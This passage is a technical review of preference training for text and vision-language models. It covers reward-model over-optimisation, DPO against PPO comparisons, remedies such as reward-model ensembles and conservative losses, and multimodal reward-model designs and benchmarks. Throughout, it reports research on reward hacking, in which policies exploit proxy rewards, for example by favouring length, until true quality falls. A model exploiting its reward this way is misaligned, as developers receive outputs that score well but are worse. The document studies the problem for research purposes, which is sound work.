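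A reward's reliance on particular words may matter more when the input includes an image. Preference pairs that target hallucinations often differ by a single object, such as a dog in a bicycle's basket. Training with an implicit reward could lower the probability of "dog" for any image of a bicycle, even when there is a dog in the basket. An explicit reward model could learn the same shortcut if its internal representation of the response contains little information about the image.

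## Experiments on text models: over-optimisation and direct comparisons

Experiments on text models cannot establish how a method behaves on images, but they make it easier to isolate causes. Researchers comparing multimodal methods often change the data, the loss and the starting model together, whereas on text they have more often changed one and held the others fixed. Several teams have also replaced human judges with a large reward model, whose score for each response is treated as the true one.

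### Over-optimising a reward model

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because detecting small changes in quality at many points in training takes many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and defined its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. Then they optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

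They optimised using PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Best-of-n changes the distribution of outputs without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with

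$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Suppose that $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 samples, and returns to zero at $d = 4$, which would take about 24 million. The RL curve falls more gently after its peak. Its gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak, against 4 times for best-of-n.

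Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it against a run up to n = 60,000, so its fit beyond n = 1,000 is a real prediction. The RL formula is less reliable because it implies an infinite slope at the start of training, which can't be right.

One of their examples, which shows detail lost in the averages, used a proxy with 12 million parameters and the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

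| Samples (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model scored a tornado above the right answer. But the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment defines the gold model's scores as the truth, so it doesn't measure any gap between those scores and what people want.

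For the gold score to fall rather than level off, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think that errors of this kind account for most of $b$. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would be less efficient but never harmful. Selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise, and if the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, each extra proxy point would bring half a gold point.

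In the RL runs, the gold score peaked higher and later with larger reward models, because $b$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew while a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies barely beat chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated training on the same ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, going over the same 2,000 four times reduced it to 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

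A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance from the initial policy, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Its effect on true quality was therefore like that of stopping training early, which limits how far the policy moves without improving the direction. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. The finding weakens one theoretical argument for RLHF, that its KL term also applies to responses that appear in no preference pair. PPO also moved much further in KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score,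 so KL figures from different methods are not comparable.

They found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction $p$ suit any given prompt, and a policy can only use the comparisons to choose among those. The largest of $m$ such rewards exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$, and the policy's gain over its starting point, Δ, obeys

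$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. The bound doesn't depend on how the policy uses the comparisons, so within this model it limits DPO as much as RLHF. It also suggests how to set the budget. $K$ should grow roughly as $\log(pM)$, since a smaller budget leaves improvement unused and a larger one invites over-optimisation.

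To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the proposed law, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Under either logarithmic curve, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and another 500-fold increase would raise it by only 22%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training, so whether PPO or DPO follows the same law is still an open question.

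### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO's implicit reward is a property of the policy itself, so over-optimisation cannot be defined as a separate score rising while quality falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, instead call a policy over-optimised when moving further from the reference model makes its responses worse.

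Researchers trained Pythia text models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with three direct losses. All three depend on the gap $z$ between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(z)$, IPO minimises $(z-1)^2$, and SLiC minimises $\max(0, 1-z)$, which gives no incentive to widen the gap beyond 1. The researchers tried seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, both after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints.

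Win rates plotted against KL form the same kind of hump that Gao and colleagues found. When β was small, which let the policy move furthest, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined as the KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. The larger models over-optimised less, and at 6.9 billion parameters IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly to each other.

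Gao and colleagues' RL formula also fits these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well, so the data support the hump but give little evidence about its cause, including whether the two families share a mechanism. The two studies also don't show which family over-optimises more, since they used different models and tasks and measured quality differently.

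DPO's training statistics do not show when over-optimisation begins. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between a checkpoint's win rate and either its training loss or how accurately its implicit reward ranked preference pairs. In RLHF, the proxy score alone does not reveal over-optimisation either, so both methods need an outside measure of quality to decide when to stop training.

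A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not a reliable sign of over-optimisation either, because win rates first improved as the probability fell and only later declined. Some fall is expected when the reference model has first been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, because those responses are then typical of the reference model and training moves the policy away from that model.

The policies partly exploited response length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone explained more of the variation in implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. Length was evidently not the only shortcut, because adding a length penalty to DPO changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

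A toy experiment points to a more basic cause. After the usual supervised step, the team trained a small network on a single preference between two action sequences. Under all three losses, the network moved substantial probability to some sequences outside the pair. As the theory predicts, the loss allows this shift, and the experiment shows that it can happen in ordinary training.

### PPO against DPO on the same data

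In early 2024 the evidence on which method was better looked contradictory. DPO had produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while developers of products such as ChatGPT had used reward models and reinforcement learning. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming. Their comparison included an iterative form of DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a learned reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains the policy on the labelled responses.

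| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved in 5 attempts | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

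The dialogue and safety rows come from Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the programming rows come from Code Llama with 34 billion. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of the direct comparisons on the dialogue task, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

DPO needed changes to its starting model and training data to reach its safety figure. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same start. Fine-tuning first on the dataset's own safe responses raised DPO to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step lowered the helpfulness score from +2.46 to −2.86, because the model learns helpfulness from pairs of safe responses. The comparison is therefore partly about robustness,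 since PPO worked despite a mismatch between the starting model and the preference data, while DPO needed these changes.

The programming results are the most dramatic but the least relevant to learned rewards. The reward was verifiable, based on whether a program passed its tests, so the results can't show that a reward model is worth training. DPO scored zero on CodeContests, but the model was producing meaningless code after one pass through the data, which looks more like a failed training run than a typical DPO result. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse on APPS than supervised fine-tuning, scoring 29.4% against 30.0% on introductory problems.

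PPO's results depended heavily on its implementation. A basic version with small batches solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model during training to 44.4%. Two teams could therefore both use PPO and reach opposite conclusions about how it compares with DPO. The implementation mattered far less on dialogue, where even basic PPO scored 0.706, well ahead of DPO.

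*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found a smaller gap between the two methods over a broader set of tests. It compared 13-billion-parameter models trained with each method on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both, and evaluated them on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher than DPO with all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

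Some of these average gains depend largely on a single dataset. Training on Chatbot Arena's preferences reduced safety under both methods, but less under PPO (79.4 against 67.3). Without that dataset, PPO's average advantage in safety disappears. Most of the gain in reasoning likewise comes from one dataset, Nectar. The gain in coding is the most robust, because it appears on every dataset.

The dataset mattered much more than the algorithm. Training with DPO on each of 14 datasets gave average scores from 51.5 to 61.0. A developer with a weak dataset would gain more by replacing it than by switching to PPO.

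Better reward models also did not reliably produce better policies. Using a reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion raised the improvement from best-of-16 sampling from 5.8 points to 10.3. The same change raised the average score after PPO training only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Gao and colleagues saw steadier gains from larger reward models, but they measured success by the same gold score used to label the training pairs. Benchmarks also test skills that the preference data may barely cover.

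In the study, PPO benefited from unlabelled prompts when they closely matched the test. Training with the 70-billion-parameter reward model on questions from GSM8K's training set brought accuracy to 62%, up from 46% before preference training. Mixing extra maths and coding prompts into the general set brought no overall benefit, and in one run with Llama 3 it cut the average score from 65.8 to 58.9. The effects of over-optimisation also varied by test. With longer training, scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the responses, kept rising while scores on GSM8K and an instruction-following test fell.

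### Separating online data, the loss and the reward

These 2024 comparisons tested PPO with a reward model and fresh responses against DPO with neither, so a win for PPO could have come from the loss, the fresh responses or the reward model. Iterative DPO suggested early on that the loss was not the whole explanation, because it kept a direct loss and still closed about 60% of the gap to PPO in Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment. Lanchantin and colleagues found clearer evidence in their 2025 maths experiments, where the gain came from online data and not from the loss. But those experiments used an answer checker, and most preference training has to rely on a learned reward.

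Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested what happens then. Their framework, RPO, starts from the observation that DPO uses only the order of two responses. RPO instead trains the gap between their implicit rewards to match the gap between their scores from an explicit reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta h_\theta(x,y_1) - \beta h_\theta(x,y_2)\;\big\|\;\eta\, r(x,y_1) - \eta\, r(x,y_2)\,\big]$$

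Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, $\eta$ scales the explicit reward and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the mismatch. If $\mathbb{D}$ is the squared error and the target is constant, this gives IPO. If $\mathbb{D}$ is the KL divergence between the two predicted preference probabilities and the target gap is infinite, it gives DPO.

The framework also covers reinforcement learning. One loss uses several fresh responses to the same prompt. It measures each response's implicit and explicit rewards relative to the average of the others, and penalises the squared difference between the two. This gives the same update as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an established reinforcement-learning algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no value model. With online data, the distinction between a direct loss and reinforcement learning is therefore partly notational.

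Sun and colleagues treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained Llama 3 models and measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's responses higher than those of the SFT model, so 50% means no improvement. They ran RPO with the KL version of $\mathbb{D}$ and four responses per prompt.

| Method | Source of reward | 8B model | 70B model |
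|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, offline | true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, online | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO, online | true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, online | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RLOO, online | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

Moving RPO online with the true judge added more than eight points at both sizes. With a reward model learned from the preference pairs, online training barely improved on the SFT model and did far worse than offline DPO. The learned score kept rising during training while the true score fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The choice of loss also mattered more than Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest. At 70 billion parameters, RPO beat RLOO by seven points online, and RLOO training became unstable partway through. However, this compares only one run per method, and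 the two were almost level at 8 billion.

Sun and colleagues used the learned reward only online, so their study can't show whether offline training on labels from the same reward model would have been safer. They also didn't try to find the best way to train a reward model, and they suggest that their simple approach was probably not enough.

That may explain the conflict with the 2024 studies, in which PPO with a learned reward beat DPO. Swamy and colleagues likewise improved on offline DPO with a reward model trained on the same pairs. These results no longer support a general ranking of PPO and DPO. They suggest that fresh responses help when the reward used to score them is accurate, and that a policy trained directly on the original pairs can do better when it isn't. It remains unclear how accurate the reward must be for online training to be worthwhile, and neither Sun and colleagues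 nor *Unpacking DPO and PPO* locates that threshold. Sun and colleagues compared offline DPO with online training at two extremes, the true judge and a weak learned reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that PPO beat DPO on the same preference data with reward models of both 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy for an over-optimised reward model is to replace it as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gain is

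$$R = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\,b\,d$ to the gold score. The estimate assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It also implies that new reward models reduce the errors that grow with distance, but not the inefficiency from ordinary noise.

Pessimistic rewards are meant to limit the same growing errors by penalising uncertain scores. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose three models score one description 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and another 3.0, 0.5 and 0.1. The second has the higher average, but a pessimistic reward favours the first because its lowest score is 0.9 rather than 0.1. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic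 reward succeeds, as long as the data cover the right responses. In experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. This would be expected if models trained on the same pairs share some mistakes, because they would then give similar wrong scores and the errors would not show up as uncertainty.

Behaviour-supported regularisation is more selective than a KL penalty. It lowers the value only of responses that would be improbable in the reward model's training data, whereas a KL penalty discourages any movement away from the reference model, even towards responses that the reward model can judge well.

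On the direct side, many remedies change the loss so that a single label cannot demand an infinite gap. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that each label is correct only with probability $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -c \log \sigma(z) - (1-c) \log \sigma(-z)$$

For $c = 0.9$, the loss is lowest at $z = \log 9$, the same gap as when nine people in ten agree, and widening the gap further raises the loss. DPO-COV combines measures against corrupted labels, over-optimisation and verbosity.

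The evidence for finite targets is mixed. IPO, which has a finite target, over-optimised least in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. But in Sun and colleagues' offline runs, RPO with two responses per prompt, which used the judge's actual gap as its target, did no better than DPO. RPO's win rate was 69.1% against DPO's 70.5% at 8 billion parameters, and 78.7% against 81.7% at 70 billion. These results may be compatible, because Sun and colleagues used the true judge to pick the best checkpoint of each run, and a method whose main advantage is a slower decline gains little from that kind of test. A finite target also does not constrain responses that appear in no pair.

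Fresh responses do address those, and repeated rounds of training have also helped direct losses. Sun and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 93.8% on unfamiliar prompts after three online rounds, and the gap between online and offline training narrowed with each round. But the true judge supplied the reward throughout. Xu and colleagues instead used a learned reward model to label each round of iterative DPO. The share of safe responses rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.9% after four, while helpfulness barely changed and stayed far below PPO's.

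## How multimodal reward models are built and how accurately they rank answers

For text models, training on fresh responses helped when the reward used to score them was accurate. Scoring answers to questions about images is harder, because the reward model has to check the response against the image as well as judge how it reads. Developers have tried several designs, which differ mainly in what the model produces before it gives a score.

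One example can illustrate most of them. A photo shows five bicycles in a rack, two of them without a front wheel, and the prompt asks how many could be ridden away. Response A counts five bicycles, subtracts two and answers three. Response B counts six, subtracts two and answers four.

### Turning an image and an answer into a score

The simplest design attaches the scalar head of a text reward model to a vision-language model. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The image encoder turns the photo into tokens, and the language model processes them together with the prompt and one response. The head then gives that response a score, which might be 1.8 for response A and 0.9 for response B. Training uses the ordinary pairwise loss and leaves the image encoder frozen.

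The training set has about 190,000 comparisons, 70% of them with images. It combines GPT-4o's judgements of image responses, AI feedback from the public RLAIF-V dataset, human preferences on text, and about 50,000 in-house comparisons on maths and science problems, where people judged correctness and reasoning. A preliminary reward model scored the public data. Where the chosen response scored low, or only slightly higher than the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen response. This should make the labels cleaner, but it may also give the chosen responses a recognisable style. A reward model can lower its loss by learning that style without using the image.

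Scoring responses one at a time also means processing the image again for each. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, instead put all the candidate responses into one sequence and compute a score at the end of each. They train on the probability of picking the best response:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(r_{\text{best}})}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}$$

With two responses, this reduces to the pairwise loss. Scoring four responses to a video together takes up to 3.9 times less computing time than scoring them separately, and for four responses to an image it takes about half the time. The model can also compare responses, because it can use the earlier ones when scoring each new one. However, a response's score now depends on the other responses and on its place in the sequence. The team shuffled the order during training to discourage position bias.

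A single number gives no hint of why response B lost. VL-MDR, the model that Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, describe, scores 21 separate qualities, such as object counting, object location and geometry. One part of the model predicts from the image and prompt alone which qualities matter, and keeps the top three. Another part gives these three weights $\alpha_k$ that sum to one. A third scores the response on each quality, and the reward is

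$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

For the bicycle question, suppose the model selects counting, the attributes of single objects and common-sense reasoning, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Response A scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 after the logistic function, for a reward of 0.77. Response B scores 0.3 on counting and the same as A on the other two, for a reward of 0.52. A developer can tell from these scores that B miscounted but reasoned correctly from the wrong count.

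The loss has three parts: a cross-entropy term that trains the choice of qualities, a margin loss on the score for each labelled quality, and a margin loss on the overall reward. The margin loss is $\max(0,\, 0.3 - \text{gap})$, so it falls to zero once the better response leads by 0.3. Here the overall gap is 0.25, so the margin loss is 0.05. For ties, the loss is the squared gap.

Chen and colleagues started with 414,000 pairs from seven public datasets. They had three large vision-language models judge every pair and kept the 321,000 on which all three agreed with the original label. This removes many wrong labels, but presumably also some hard pairs that people labeled correctly and the models misjudged, which are the most useful pairs for training a new reward model.

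Three versions of the model were trained on the same 200,000 pairs and tested on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark described below, to find the source of the improvement. With a single scalar score, accuracy was 64.6%. With 21 scores and the selection step, it was 68.7% without labels for the separate qualities and 70.8% with them. The 21 scores and the selection step therefore account for about two-thirds of the gain.

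### Writing before scoring

MM-RLHF-Reward, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, first writes a critique of the response and then scores it. The scoring layer takes the image, the prompt, the response and the critique $c$ as input. The loss adds ordinary next-token training on critiques to the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, y) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,c_w) - r(x,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

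A good critique of response B would correct its count of bicycles in the photo from six to five, and the score would then be low. If the critique wrongly confirms the count of six, the scoring layer gets misleading evidence and may well score B as highly as A.

The data took unusual effort to collect. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking responses to 30,000 prompts and giving reasons, producing over 120,000 comparison pairs. Each question that called for a long answer took over eight minutes on average. When all the responses were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they inserted errors. Their reasons were accurate but short, so the team had GPT-4o expand them into fuller critiques for training.

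Zhang and colleagues measured how much the critiques matter on a small benchmark drawn from the same dataset. "All pairs right" is the share of prompts for which the model orders every pair of responses correctly.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly | All pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, no critique | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on the annotators' short reasons | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on the expanded critiques | 85% | 67% |
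| Same model, given human critiques at test time | 93% | 87% |

Human critiques remove about half of the remaining errors in ranking pairs of answers. The errors therefore often come from the critique the model writes, and less often from turning that critique into a score. Averaging the scores from several sampled critiques lowered accuracy because the sample occasionally included an inaccurate critique.

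R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think are generative judges, which have no scoring layer. They take the image, the prompt and both responses, write out their reasoning and then state which response is better. Because the verdict is text, developers can train a judge by next-token prediction on written judgements. LLaVA-Critic, an earlier judge, has a public dataset of 113,000 examples with scores and rankings from GPT-4o. Developers can also use reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward, given when the judge's verdict matches the label. *MSRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning in stages, starting with text, and reports that this greatly reduces the multimodal data needed in the final stage. *Rationale Matters* (2026) describes a judge that writes its own evaluation criteria before comparing the responses.

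These judges are moderately slower. When Chen and colleagues ran all of VL-RewardBench on one GPU, UnifiedReward-Think took 0.52 hours, while Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR each took 0.22. They also report 0.22 hours for MM-RLHF-Reward, which is hard to reconcile with writing a critique for every response. A bigger inconvenience for reinforcement learning is that a verdict on two responses doesn't give each one a score. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 verdicts, which may contradict one another.

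### Scoring steps and checking answers

Suppose response C counts six bicycles, finds three without a front wheel and answers three. The answer is right, but only because two mistakes cancel. A process reward model scores each step of a response separately, so it can penalise both. VisualPRM is a multimodal example. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers trained it on step-level multimodal data, and it works well for choosing among several sampled solutions. The usual loss for a model of this kind is cross-entropy over the steps,

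$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[z_t \log p_t + (1-z_t) \log(1-p_t)\big]$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if step $t$ is correct and $p_t$ is the predicted probability that it is.

The step scores still have to be combined into one reward. If response C's three steps score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.4 and their minimum is 0.1. If the reward is the average, a policy can offset a wrong count by adding many easy, correct steps, while the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step, even if that score is mistaken.

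Step labels are the bottleneck, because someone has to judge every step against the image. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the SVIP benchmark, which can avoid this by converting a chain of reasoning into an executable visual program and labelling each step automatically. VLRMBench, another benchmark in the survey, uses AI labels that people verified to test how well models judge steps and whole outcomes and critique errors.

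Hybrid rewards instead use a learned score only where no rule can check the answer. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO on 21,000 image questions. About three-quarters had answers that a rule could check, and these earned a reward of 1 or 0. For the remaining open-ended questions, the reward was the score from Skywork-VL Reward. In this setup, the rule would score the bicycle question and give responses A and C a reward of 1 each.

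| Reward for correctness | Average on three maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.3% |
| Learned score on every question | 42.3% |
| Rule, plus text similarity on open-ended questions | 43.8% |
| Rule, plus learned score on open-ended questions | 45.1% |

The text-similarity version replaces the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 22-million-parameter one that measures how close a response is to a reference answer. It still beats the learned score alone. The 45.1% includes a small reward for correct formatting, without which the figure is 44.4%. Gulhane and Indurthi attribute the weakness of the purely learned reward to its tendency to score wordy explanations above correct ones. The maths benchmarks provide little evidence about performance on open-ended questions, where the learned score is supposed to be useful.

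They also noticed that trained policies drifted towards short, incomplete answers, and added a penalty for wrong responses shorter than the shortest correct one in the group. The penalty raised the average slightly, to 45.5%, as scores rose on two benchmarks and fell on the third.

### What the benchmarks contain

Reward-model benchmarks use labelled pairs of responses that should not be in the reward model's training data. The model scores or compares the two responses in each pair. Its accuracy is the share of pairs where its choice matches the label, and random guessing gives 50%.

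| Benchmark | Size | What the pairs cover |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,247 pairs | hallucination (749), reasoning (317), general prompts (181) |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs, 4,711 public | correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety, visual questions |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 1,000 pairs per task | image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, reasoning |
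| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 pairs | multiple choice, long answers, short answers, safety, video |

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) uses expert-annotated responses from various vision-language models. At its release in February 2025, the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only 72% accuracy. VL-RewardBench also measures agreement with human preferences. Because hallucination makes up 60% of that benchmark, researchers usually report both overall accuracy, which counts every pair equally, and a macro average, which counts every category equally (*BaseReward*, 2025).

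MM-RLHF-RewardBench comes from the same annotators and dataset that trained MM-RLHF-Reward, which gives that model an advantage. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) also uses the benchmark's two measures, which are accuracy on pairs and Acc+, the measure from the critique experiment that requires every pair for a prompt to be ranked correctly. Random guessing scores well below 50% on Acc+ because, for a prompt with four ranked responses, a random ordering is right once in 24 times. The benchmark has only 170 pairs, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of at least five points either way.

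Overlap with training data is a more awkward problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a source of training data for both Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR. It is unclear how much this inflates their scores. In the worst case, if all 326 were hallucination pairs and Skywork-VL Reward had memorised every one, its accuracy on the remaining hallucination pairs would be 64%, compared with the published 80% for all of them. The real effect is probably smaller, because both teams filtered the data before training.

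### Scores by category

The table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o is a general model from 2024, prompted to act as a judge.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0% | 50.5% | 57.6% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 68.8% |
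| UnifiedReward-Think | 77.4% | 72.5% | 65.6% | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| VL-MDR | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 71.8% |
| R1-Reward | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 71.4% |

The category scores in the R1-Reward row come from *MSRL*, and its overall accuracy is their average weighted by category size. The rest of the table comes from Chen and colleagues. Overall, VL-MDR ranks only one more pair correctly than Skywork-VL Reward. The choice of average makes a bigger difference, since R1-Reward is four points ahead of VL-MDR overall but slightly behind on the macro average, because it is strongest in the largest category.

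The trained reward models mostly rank answers more accurately than GPT-4o on hallucination and general prompts. None does so on reasoning prompts, where the best of them, VL-MDR, scores 69.1%, one point below GPT-4o. That gap is within the margin of error, which is about five points for 317 pairs. *Rationale Matters*, a later paper, reports a higher hallucination accuracy of 93.1% for its best judge.

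One possible reason is that a model may be able to judge a hallucination pair by looking for a single object in the image, while judging a chain of reasoning may require solving the problem.

MM-RLHF-Reward's low score is surprising because the model was trained on carefully annotated data. Zhang and colleagues report the same category scores, so a faulty rerun doesn't explain it. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, Chen and colleagues measured 82.3% for MM-RLHF-Reward, compared with 70.6% for Skywork-VL Reward. The two benchmarks measure different things, so a ranking of reward models on one doesn't hold on the other.

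Multimodal RewardBench shows how uneven a single model can be. These figures also come from Chen and colleagues.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Coding | Safety | Visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.9% | 76.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 86.8% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 67.1% | 58.4% | 57.9% | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.7% | 70.8% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 83.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 66.7% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 55.3% | 79.5% |
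| VL-MDR | 69.0% | 78.2% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 84.4% |

VL-MDR has the best maths score here but does worse than guessing on code, possibly because code and sequence reasoning make up only 0.1% of the quality labels in its training data. Its near-chance score on safety is harder to explain this way, because safety and ethics make up almost 10% of the labels.

Response length may partly explain how accurately reward models rank answers. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports results for reward heads on models of two sizes. The 2-billion-parameter version tended to give longer responses lower scores, and it was 96.7% accurate on safety and bias pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version tended to give longer responses higher scores, and it was 56.9% accurate on the same category. This is only a correlation, but it would be expected if the safe answer in these pairs is usually a short refusal.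 A model could then rank the pairs accurately by favoring short answers, without assessing their safety.

The newest comparison, from Yang, Ma and colleagues in April 2026, covers six benchmarks. Their 4-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-5 as a judge on VL-RewardBench (a macro average of 82.2% to 75.0%) and MM-RLHF-RewardBench (92.4% to 71.8%). On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 73.2%, below the 82.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 85.6% that *Rationale Matters* reports for its judge.

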